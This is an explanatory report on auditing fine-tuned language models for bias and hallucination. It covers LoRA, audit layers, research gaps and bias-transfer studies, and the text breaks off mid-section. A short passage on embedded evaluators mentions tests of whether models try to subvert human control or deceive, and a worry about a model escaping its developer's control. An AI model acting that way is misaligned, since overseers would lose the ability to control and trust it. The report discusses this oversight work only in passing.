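# Auditing domain-adapted language models for bias and hallucination after fine-tuning

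## Model audits, application audits and what fine-tuning changes

An audit of a language model is a structured test whose results somebody else, such as a hospital, bank or regulator, will rely on. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. A few large companies make general-purpose models, and many other organisations then fine-tune them, which means training them further on medical, legal, financial or scientific material before use. Bias and hallucination matter a good deal in these fields. Bias is an unjustified difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people. Hallucination is output that presents as fact something that is false or that its supposed source does not support. Most tests for either fault take place on the general model before release, and fine-tuning then changes the model that was tested.

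### From base model to application

Development begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection inside it, until its predictions are good. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers and often rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Strictly speaking, the base model is what pre-training alone produces. For audits of adapted models, it is more useful to define the base model as the general-purpose model that somebody adapts, whether or not it has already had instruction tuning.

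Fine-tuning produces an adapted model by continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Suppose W is one of the model's weight matrices, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, A and B hold 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1 per cent of the almost 16.8 million in W. QLoRA applies the same method to a compressed copy of the model.

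LoRA leaves the original weights untouched, but the model's behaviour can still change because every answer depends on the sum of those weights and the learned update, BA. Removing BA restores the exact starting model, so an auditor can directly compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning has made it practical for a hospital department to build its own model. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on one consumer graphics card matched a leading commercial service at extracting structured facts from radiology reports.

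People usually use a model through an application, which combines the model with standing prompts, filters, an interface and often retrieval, which fetches documents relevant to a question and supplies them to the model as sources. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is an application. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adaptation that updates the weights from adaptation that configures a fixed model through prompts, retrieval, tools and guardrails. Either can change what the user reads. Google's *MedGemma* guide, for developers who build on the company's open medical models, calls for the same level of validation after a prompt change as after any other adaptation.

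### Two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination

*Position is Power* (2025) divides the harms of bias into representational harms, which concern how a model portrays people, and allocative harms, which concern who gets resources or access. *LLM Harms* (2025) reports an earlier finding that 17 per cent of responses to questions about assistive technology contained infantilising language. This is a representational harm because the language demeans the people it describes but does not itself deny them resources such as a loan or a hospital bed.

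Auditors usually look for unequal decisions with a counterfactual test, which changes one personal detail in an input, keeps the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave models from five providers the same startup pitch, varied only the founder's name and university, and asked whether to invest and how much. In all 16 runs, founders from elite universities received more money. The test measures that difference, but someone still has to judge whether it is unjustified, since an investor might defend the preference.

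*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third category, quality of service, and treats unequal allocation as a direct consequence of biased portrayal. That seems too strong a claim to guide testing. A model can write about every founder in the same courteous tone and still assign smaller sums to some of them, and a test of the prose alone would miss the difference.

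Hallucination also comes in two kinds. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes closed-book answering, where a model relies on what it learned in training, from answering from material it is given. Its published examples include pictures. In one, a model was asked when a Mexican locomotive in a photograph was introduced. It recalled the wrong dates from memory, giving 1939 for the line and 1945 for the engine, while the reference answer is 1949. In another, a model misreported what was in view, describing the artist's signature as white text on a mural when the name appears in black below the painting. In a hospital, a model might recall a wrong dose from training, or it might write a summary that lists an allergy the patient's notes rule out.

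A model can be fairly good at answering from memory and poor at answering from a supplied document, or the reverse. On the FACTS tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1 per cent closed-book and 36.2 per cent on answers that had to rest on a supplied document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 and 62.1 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both. These figures are not hallucination rates, because low accuracy can also come from declining to answer, but they are a reason to measure the two kinds of error separately. This matters most for applications with retrieval, which depend on using documents accurately, because many tests of a model alone measure only what it answers from memory.

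### The three-layered blueprint

Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi proposed in 2023 that audits of language models should have three layers. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) restated the scheme for systems that also produce images, audio or code.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. Auditors review how the company manages risk, compile records of how it designed, trained and tested the model, and identify who is responsible for what. Of the three types of audit, this one requires the most access, including access to staff, internal documents and training data.

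A model audit examines the model's capabilities and limits. The 2023 version covers performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and security against the extraction of training data. The auditor needs access to the model similar to its developer's, but does not need to see the rest of the company. Mökander and colleagues recommend testing only characteristics that are socially relevant, measurable with existing tools, and "predictably transferable", meaning that results for the model should carry over to products built on it.

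An application audit examines one product. Auditors first check whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the model developer's intended uses. They then assess the product's effects on different groups of users, before launch and continuously afterwards. Ordinary access to inputs and outputs is often enough.

Application auditors are supposed to use reports from model audits to decide which weaknesses to look for. The developer should receive logs from applications and use them to redesign the model and revise its documentation. Governance auditors check that the developer has a procedure for taking in that feedback. The blueprint places truthfulness mainly at the model level and discrimination mainly at the application level, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction.

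In this scheme, only the application audit covers fine-tuning by another organisation, and the 2023 version recommends that audit more selectively than the other two. The model audit happens after initial training and before adaptation, so it covers the base model. The governance audit covers the base model's developer. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for downstream organisations but left them out to keep the scheme practicable.

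An application audit does test the adapted model as part of the product, and the product's behaviour is what matters to a patient. But an auditor who sees only the product's inputs and outputs cannot easily tell whether the fine-tuning, the retrieval or the prompt caused a fault, and cannot see what a filter is blocking until somebody removes it. Unless somebody repeats the model audit on the adapted model, the blueprint relies on an assumption that the original results carry over.

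Google's own figures for MedGemma, which it adapted from its general-purpose Gemma 3, give a reason to check how fine-tuning changes a model. According to the *MedGemma 1 model card*, medical training raised the smaller version's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 50.7 to 64.4. On questions about synthetic patient records, the score fell from 70.9 to 67.6. Such a change between a base model and its adapted version is called drift. The records test covers only 19 invented patients, so the fall may be partly noise, but a buyer who had seen only the exam result would have expected the records score to rise.

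Many derivative models may be untested. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models labelled as derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It warns that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the safety training the originals had. Mökander and colleagues argue that people retrain and re-upload open models so often that it is hard to know which version to audit, and when.

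### What is tested, and when

The blueprint calls for auditing the model before release and monitoring the application continuously. In practice, either can be tested before or after release, and there are examples of all four combinations.

Google tested MedGemma as a standalone model before release. It probed for stereotyping and harmful medical inaccuracies, mainly in English, with safety filters switched off to expose the model's own behaviour. Facchini also tested models rather than products, but audited ones already on sale, three times over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, providers retired two and withdrew a third from the access route Facchini was using. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth.

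Two hospital projects tested whole applications. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an assistant on the closed network of Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. Its developers ran 13 scripted scenarios four times each, and the expected components started every time in 12 of them. They ran five scenarios with synthetic data on the hospital's machine. Such tests suit the period before launch because they put no patient at risk. However, a component that starts correctly can still produce a false or unfair answer. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports that the evaluation at University Hospital Bonn included a prospective pilot in clinical practice, and that the system is now a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees.

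| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Model by itself** | Google tests MedGemma for harmful portrayal with filters off | Facchini repeats an investment test on models already on sale |
| **Whole application** | Scripted scenarios with synthetic patient data, of the kind in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* | Evaluation during clinical use, as in the Bonn radiology pilot |

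"Before deployment" is also ambiguous because it can mean before or after a model's release. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes releasing a model, which makes it available to others, from deploying a system, which puts it into use. Months can pass between the two, and other organisations fine-tune the model in that interval. A test of the adapted model therefore belongs in the upper left cell with Google's test, but it takes place after Google has finished its work, and someone else has to run it.

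### Who can see what when a hospital fine-tunes a model

Suppose a hospital downloads MedGemma, fine-tunes it with LoRA on several years of its own notes, and builds it into a tool that drafts new notes for doctors to correct. A similar tool already exists. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, MedGemma-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on hospital records from a research database. The Qwen version has been in use at a public hospital for more than six months and helps draft thousands of notes a day.

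MedGemma is an open-weight model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a model whose developer publishes the weights but not the training data and code. Once the hospital has its copy, Google can't see what the hospital does with it unless the hospital chooses to report back. Chae and colleagues observe that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with them.

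| | Original developer (Google) | Hospital | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Yes | Yes, by download | Yes, by download |
| Original training data | Yes | Names of public datasets, short descriptions of private ones | Same as the hospital |
| Adapted weights | No | Yes | Only if the hospital agrees |
| Fine-tuning data (patient notes) | No | Yes | Only under a data agreement |
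| Prompts, retrieval and filters | No | Yes | Only if the hospital shares them |
| Logs of drafts and corrections | No | Yes, if it keeps them | Only if the hospital shares them |
| Patient outcomes | No | In part, since patients also seek care elsewhere | Only through the hospital |

The hospital has the best view in almost every row, but it may not have the staff to use it. Google's model card leaves the job to the hospital all the same. It tells developers to validate any application on data that represent the intended setting, including patients' age and sex, and it advises against using the model without such validation. The outside auditor may have the skill and the independence, yet needs the hospital's consent for everything that the fine-tuning touched. (Whether the law obliges anyone to give that consent is a separate matter.)

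Access to the fine-tuning data can help auditors find possible biases that test scores don't reveal. Nagar and colleagues excluded every admission that was followed by another admission or by death within two years, because they wanted the model to learn from successful care. Their adapted model scored 84.91 per cent on clinical reasoning, compared with 75.28 per cent for the Qwen model it was based on. But the test cases come from the same dataset, so the gain doesn't show how well the model works for the excluded patients. If those patients are more often old or poor, the model may serve these groups less well, and an auditor who saw only the score would have no reason to check.

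The table would be different for a closed model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider keeps the weights private and charges for both fine-tuning and use. The hospital would still hold the notes, logs and outcomes, but it could not inspect the adapted model or be sure that it would stay unchanged. Facchini's study covers models served this way and excludes those that an organisation runs on its own machines, where the organisation decides when anything changes.

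Running the model in-house helps an audit only if the hospital keeps records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends linking each training run to a specific dataset version, and versioning prompts and retrieval indexes with a named person responsible for each change. If the hospital also keeps the original model, an auditor can run the same counterfactual test on both models, with the same prompts and no filters, to measure how much fine-tuning changed the results.

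## Why most evaluation stops at the general-purpose model

An auditor can compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but published research concentrates on the general-purpose model, before anyone has built a product on it. The evidence for this comes mainly from two surveys, one of research papers and one of the reports that developers and outsiders publish about particular models.

### What companies and universities study

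For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used keywords and then an OpenAI model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A second OpenAI model sorted these into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts.

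Company papers fell increasingly into two categories, alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and testing and evaluation. Most of this work takes place before deployment. Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the testing papers by stage and found that only about 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with deployed systems, for example through usage logs or studies of real users. That range is rough because both models left many papers unclassified.

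In their survey of papers on generative AI, Strauss and colleagues found that 67 of 1,527 company papers (4 per cent) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6 per cent) dealt with high-stakes deployment matters, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. The totals include papers that have nothing to do with safety. When a paper had authors at several institutions, the survey split credit for it among those institutions.

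The search for these papers matched keywords in titles and abstracts, which identify a paper's subject but not the stage at which testing took place. A paper that measures hallucination in a general-purpose model on a standard set of questions counts towards the 4 per cent, although it is a model audit. The keywords are also narrow. The medical ones include "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper that mentions only patients or radiology, and legal work has no separate category apart from copyright.

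But Strauss and colleagues class only 26 per cent of the matching medical papers and 18 per cent of the financial ones as safety research. That comes to roughly 16 papers on medicine and 8 on finance from eleven leading institutions in just over five years. Even if the keywords missed half of the relevant work, the total would be small.

The choice of institutions matters more for adapted models because hospitals, banks and law firms do much of the fine-tuning. A hospital's study of its own model enters this sample only if a co-author works at one of the eleven institutions. The survey is therefore good evidence of what the leading AI developers and computer science departments choose to study, but weak evidence of how much auditing of adapted models happens elsewhere.

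### What developers report when they release a model

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They rated the detail each gave on seven subjects, which include bias, unequal performance across groups, and privacy, but not hallucination. On each subject, a score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the test.

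Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64, but Reuel and colleagues sampled the two groups differently. They found the outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, so a search for bias would rarely have turned up a paper with nothing on bias. They included developers' reports regardless of content and scored each one 0 for every subject it left out. The gap would probably be smaller if both groups had been sampled the same way.

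Of the developers' 186 release reports, 125 contained no evaluation of bias and 121 contained no evaluation of unequal performance. An organisation that wants to measure drift in bias after fine-tuning will therefore often have no published result to compare with, and will have to test the base model too.

Reporting on bias has also declined, though not steadily. The average score was 1.5 for the four models released in the first quarter of 2023 and 0.23 for the 22 released in the third quarter of 2024. It then rose to 1.09 for the 11 models in the third quarter of 2025. Some of this movement may reflect which companies released models in a given quarter. Changes within a single company are better evidence, and Reuel and colleagues found the same tendency at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta published detailed bias evaluations with its early Llama models but only vague mentions with its most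 recent release in the sample.

The scoring seems fairly reliable, since two people independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85 per cent of them. But the scores measure how much a report disclosed, not how good the test was. A developer could get a 3 for thoroughly describing a poor test, or a 0 for running an excellent test and keeping the results private.

The survey by Reuel and colleagues included instruction-tuned general-purpose models but excluded models fine-tuned for particular uses. Its figures therefore don't measure how often anyone tests a medical or legal model for bias, and the 2.64 is not evidence that outsiders adequately evaluate adapted models.

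### Possible explanations

Commercial incentives are the explanation with the most direct evidence. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This person added that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it in the current political climate. Another said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it is more likely to damage their reputation. This fits the release reports, half of which included some evaluation of sensitive content, while only a third included any evaluation of bias. Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, but the accounts deserve some weight because people rarely volunteer such things about their employers.

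Strauss and colleagues add a legal motive. A company that publishes research on harm from its own product may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. That is plausible, but such incentives can't be the whole explanation, because university researchers don't share them and still devoted only 6 per cent of their papers to the high-stakes subjects.

Lack of access could explain the universities' share. Companies hold the logs of what users asked and what the model answered, while independent researchers mostly work from press reports of failures and a few public collections of chats. Even a company's own research may leave out business customers. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-protecting tool for analysing conversations, covered people using Anthropic's own app but not businesses that connect their products to the model. When a hospital runs an open-weight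 model itself, the developer usually has no logs either. Access doesn't explain the companies' 4 per cent, however, because they already have many logs. The two explanations work better together, since companies have little reason to publish on the data they hold, and universities, which have more reason to publish, lack that data.

General-purpose models are also more convenient to evaluate. A benchmark has fixed questions and scoring, so a researcher can run twenty general-purpose models through it and publish a ranking. A test built on one hospital's notes gives a result for one model, and nobody outside the hospital can repeat it. The evidence that this convenience steers research is indirect. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content gets more attention partly because it is easier to define and measure. Reuel and colleagues also found that outside evaluators tested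 American models most and Chinese models next, which they attribute mainly to popularity. If so, a fine-tuned model with a single user would probably get little outside evaluation.

A result for one popular base model might also be relevant to hundreds of models derived from it. Testing each derivative would take hundreds of times as much work, and most of the results would interest only the users of the derivative tested. Testing the base model is therefore a sensible use of a limited research budget, provided that the results also hold for the derivatives.

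The developer of a general-purpose model may also know too little about the field in which someone else will use it. Reuel and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving adapted models out of their survey. They don't test this assumption, but it takes a nurse or doctor to judge whether a model has sent a patient to the wrong hospital queue, and whether a refusal of credit is justified depends on lending rules that differ between countries. Large developers can hire experts in these fields, though Google still leaves the final validation of MedGemma to the hospital.

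Strauss and colleagues suggest another influence, the tradition of existential-risk thinking, in which the main danger is a very capable model acting on its own. On that view, it makes sense to study the model and treat the product around it as secondary. Their evidence is the intellectual history of alignment research, which shows where the ideas came from but isn't enough to separate their effect from that of commercial pressure.

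### The case for testing the model first

Testing general-purpose models is still useful, because a fault in the base model can spread to everything built on it, and only the developer can correct it for everyone at once. Reuel and colleagues also argue that early testing keeps the search for bias manageable. The number of groups to compare grows quickly when an auditor combines age, sex, ethnicity and language, and it is easier to look for differences in one model than in every product that contains it.

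Suppose, for example, that correcting the base model costs 100 times as much as correcting one product, and that developers have built 1,000 products on that model. Correcting the base model is cheaper overall if the correction survives in more than 100 of the products, so it could be worth making even if it fails in most of them.

But in that case up to 900 products would still have the fault, and nobody could tell which ones without testing them. The argument is a good reason to test the base model first, but not to stop there. In several experiments, bias scores taken before adaptation were also poor predictors of bias afterwards, so a clean early result isn't a safe reason to skip testing a product.

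Other faults appear only after the developer has tested the model. If a hospital's records describe one group of patients less fully than another, the model may learn the difference during fine-tuning. When a bank's retrieval system supplies an outdated policy, the resulting error doesn't come from the base model. Such faults are easiest to find after adaptation and before launch. Strauss and colleagues point out that prompts, retrieval and filters affect what the user reads but may be missing when a developer evaluates a model.

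Reuel and colleagues accept that bias depends on the context of use and is hard to determine in a general-purpose model, and they describe early results as useful heuristics. A hospital that treats those results as a list of things to check is using them roughly as intended.

### Embedded evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, was getting access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI named four participating organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announced work does not cover the models that customers adapt. These arrangements might have helped extend research to those models, since lack of access is one of the reasons it stops at the general-purpose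 model.

| Evaluator | Company | What the evaluator examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research |
| Accenture | Anthropic | The behaviour of Anthropic's models and the strength of their safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training |
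| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, and the monitoring meant to catch it |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |

In the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first assessments cover models "during training and internal use". That excludes models that customers have fine-tuned. Accenture comes closest to customers' concerns because it helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the firm will use this experience to evaluate Anthropic's models, which is different from evaluating the versions Accenture's clients have adapted.

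Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested models too late, just before public release, when some of the most serious dangers may arise earlier, inside the company. Testing earlier is reasonable if the worry is a model that escapes its developer's control, but it draws skilled evaluators away from the stage after fine-tuning, when bias and hallucination in an adapted model appear.

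The access also has limits. Researchers told NPR that OpenAI had offered much less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with a handful of models, under an agreement that bars Transluce from publishing results on those that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

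A later round could include some adapted models. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer holds the adapted weights, and an embedded evaluator could test them if the customer agreed. That wouldn't work for an open-weight model such as MedGemma, because an evaluator in Google's offices would have no more access to the hospital's copy than Google has.

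## Whether bias scores taken before adaptation predict bias afterwards

An organisation that can't repeat a bias test after fine-tuning has to rely on the base model's score. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether such scores predict bias in the finished system. Early experiments mostly found that they don't. Newer experiments, on the kinds of model people use now, found that the pattern of bias often carries over, but that its size can change a great deal after further training or even with a longer prompt.

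### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Intrinsic measures test associations inside a model. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and words used in similar contexts have arrows pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

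WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. In a test of gender bias, X might hold career words, Y family words, A male words and B female words. Each target word w first gets a score of its own:

s(w) = (mean cosine similarity of w to the words in A) − (mean cosine similarity of w to the words in B)

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

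effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y)

Suppose "salary" has an average similarity of 0.45 to the male words and 0.25 to the female words, giving it a score of 0.20. Suppose also that "office" scores 0.10, "wedding" −0.05 and "children" −0.15. The career words then average 0.15 and the family words −0.10, a difference of 0.25. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.155, gives an effect size of about 1.6. An effect size of zero would mean that the career and family words had the same average score.

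Extrinsic measures compare how well a system performs a task for different groups. A common one uses the true-positive rate, the share of real cases that the system identifies correctly. Suppose a program that sorts online biographies by occupation recognises 78 of 100 male surgeons and 60 of 100 female surgeons. The gap is 18 percentage points and the ratio is 1.3. A recruiter who used the program to find surgeons would miss more women than men.

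Extrinsic measures are much closer to the harm, but they need a working system and test data labelled by group. Intrinsic measures became popular because they need only the model and some word lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers from that year that used WEAT or its sentence-level version. They knew of no research that had checked whether a lower score led to less bias in an application.

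### The early experiments

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems built on them. They used word2vec and fastText, two programs that give each word a single fixed embedding. They made the embeddings more or less biased by removing up to 5 per cent of the training text, or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then used each set of embeddings in a system that either detected hate speech (in English and Spanish) or worked out whom a pronoun refers to (in English only). Across hundreds of trained models, they compared the embeddings' WEAT score, a measure of bias, with the gap in the system's performance between groups.

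No relationship between WEAT scores and bias in the application held across tasks and languages. The clearest positive correlation was in the pronoun task with word2vec, where WEAT and the task both concern gender and careers, but it disappeared with fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with one of the performance gaps was positive when the finished embeddings had been altered and negative when the training text had been altered. Lowering the WEAT score could therefore have reduced bias in the application, increased it or left it unchanged.

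In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether bias survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, to sort more than 400,000 biographies into 28 occupations and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia. In the unaltered model, occupations with more bias before fine-tuning tended to have more bias afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). But changing the base model made little difference to bias after fine-tuning. A version with no pre-training had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as the fine-tuned unaltered model, with a correlation of 0.93.

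The fine-tuning data explained most of the result. When the share of biographies using "she" in an occupation was 10 per cent higher, the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates was 6.5 per cent higher. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as a standard debiasing tool did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that ratio. But balancing the numbers of male and female biographies didn't help, presumably because the texts still described men and women differently.

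Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this experiment with BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. They too found that balancing the numbers had no effect, but deleting the 75 words most closely associated with "he" and "she" reduced bias in every occupation. The title overstates the case, because in the toxicity task, deleting every mention of terms such as "gay" reduced bias only in a model with no pre-training. The pre-trained model had probably learned a hostile association from the web and kept it through fine-tuning.

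*Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) tested a wider range of 28 fill-in-the-blank models, made up of seven originals and three debiased versions of each. The three intrinsic measures were based on how often a model assigned a higher likelihood to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite. The three extrinsic measures covered classifying occupations, judging whether two sentences mean the same, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Only two of the nine pairings of an intrinsic with an extrinsic measure ranked the models in a significantly similar order when the intrinsic scores were taken before fine-tuning, and only one did when they were taken again afterwards.

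The debiased models also relearned bias as fine-tuning went on. The data for one task contained about 140,000 masculine words and 56,000 feminine ones, so a model could pick up an imbalance even though the data wasn't chosen for its views on gender. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reported that reducing bias before fine-tuning could help afterwards, but Kaneko and colleagues point out that this finding was based on one model and two datasets about gender stereotypes.

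Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied summarisation, which is closer to what people now ask of language models. They first had two models, BART and PEGASUS, complete the sentence "[name] is a citizen of" to see which nationality each associated with a person's name. After fine-tuning the models to write summaries, they swapped the names in short descriptions of people for names typical of another country. The bias carried over into some summaries, which gave the person a hallucinated nationality that matched the new name and contradicted the text. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, list this study among those that largely found intrinsic scores to be of little use. That is fair for the group as a whole, but in this study the models that rephrased more freely passed on more of their original bias.

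None of these models closely resembles those that organisations adapt today. Word2vec and fastText give "nurse" the same embedding in every sentence, while a modern model calculates the word's representation from the words around it. BERT and RoBERTa do use context, but they fill in blanks and don't normally write text. A developer turns one into a classifier by adding a new output layer and training the whole model for one narrow task. The classifier outputs a label, such as an occupation, so the researchers had to measure bias in those labels with a different test from the one they used on the base model. BART and PEGASUS do write text, but they are small and had no instruction tuning. A model such as MedGemma still answers questions after fine-tuning, so an auditor can put the same questions to it before and after.

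### Standard tests and realistic tasks

Even with the weights unchanged, a model's bias score on one task may not predict its bias on another. Lum and colleagues tested this on seven instruction-tuned models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. They call standard bias benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived questions that few users would ask. One test they used gives the model a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and asks whom "she" refers to. Another gives it "accountant is" and measures whether a male or female word is more likely to come next.

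For comparison, they had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and simple paragraphs for learners of English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per task for each of 40 occupations. Lum and colleagues then counted the pronouns and applied the same three formulas to the standard tests and the writing tasks:

- Neutrality is the average distance between the male and female shares, ignoring which is larger.
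- Skew is the average male share minus the average female share.
- Stereotype is the average share that fits the occupation's usual gender minus the share that doesn't.

The bias score depends heavily on the formula. Half of the occupations were mostly male in real life and half mostly female, so a model that made every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman would get a perfect score of zero for skew, but the worst possible scores for neutrality and stereotype.

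The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was the least biased of the three sizes on all three standard tests. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three formulas for each of three tasks). Picking a size at random would have been right in three on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. A buyer who chose a Llama 2 model by its benchmark score would have gained nothing, though results from so few models can't show that standard tests are always useless.

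Bias also varied between the writing tasks. A model with little bias in bedtime stories could have a lot in user profiles, so replacing a benchmark with one realistic test isn't enough if people will use the model for something else. Lum and colleagues recommend evaluations built around a specific use and a harm that somebody can describe.

### Bias that persists under prompting

Newer evidence suggests that a base model's biases do persist if the task stays nearly the same. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four instruction-tuned generative models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B). They kept the weights fixed and changed only how they posed the question. They first measured which of two occupations each model assigned a higher probability as the referent of a pronoun. They then posed the same question as multiple choice, with or without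 a few worked examples.

They also used one measure throughout, unlike most of the earlier studies. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model picked it when the sentence contained a male pronoun rather than a female one. They then correlated the 40 results from the first method with the 40 from the second. For gender, the correlation was at least 0.94 in every model. They repeated this for other characteristics with a different set of questions.

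| Characteristic | Lowest correlation between bias before and after prompting |
|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

A base model's score is therefore a much better guide to bias by age than to bias by nationality. The gender pattern also persisted after instruction tuning. When Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon with versions from before instruction tuning, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.98. Instruction tuning changes the weights, so further training doesn't always disturb the pattern.

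A high correlation doesn't mean that the amount of bias stayed the same. Suppose a model's bias is 40 points for carpenters, 20 for managers and −30 for nurses, and a new prompt halves all three. The correlation is a perfect 1, although half of the bias has gone. Something like this happened with the larger Llama 3. Its average bias fell from 22.0 per cent to 9.9 per cent under prompting, while the correlation was 0.94. In the smaller one, bias on sentences with a clear answer fell from 27.7 to 7.3 per cent, but on ambiguous sentences it rose slightly. (For multiple-choice questions without worked examples, the published table gives identical results for the smaller Llama and for Mistral. This looks like a copying error, so Mistral's figures for that format need some caution.)

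The correlations are also high partly because both tests use the same sentences and ask about the same pronouns. When Lum and colleagues changed the task from answering a question to writing a story, the agreement disappeared. The two results are compatible, because a model can keep stable associations between jobs and gender even if their effect on its output varies with the task.

### LoRA and similar methods

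Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations that other researchers had already filtered for quality. They trained 264 versions of these models, then discarded 10 that failed to run and 19 that could no longer hold a sensible conversation, which left 235.

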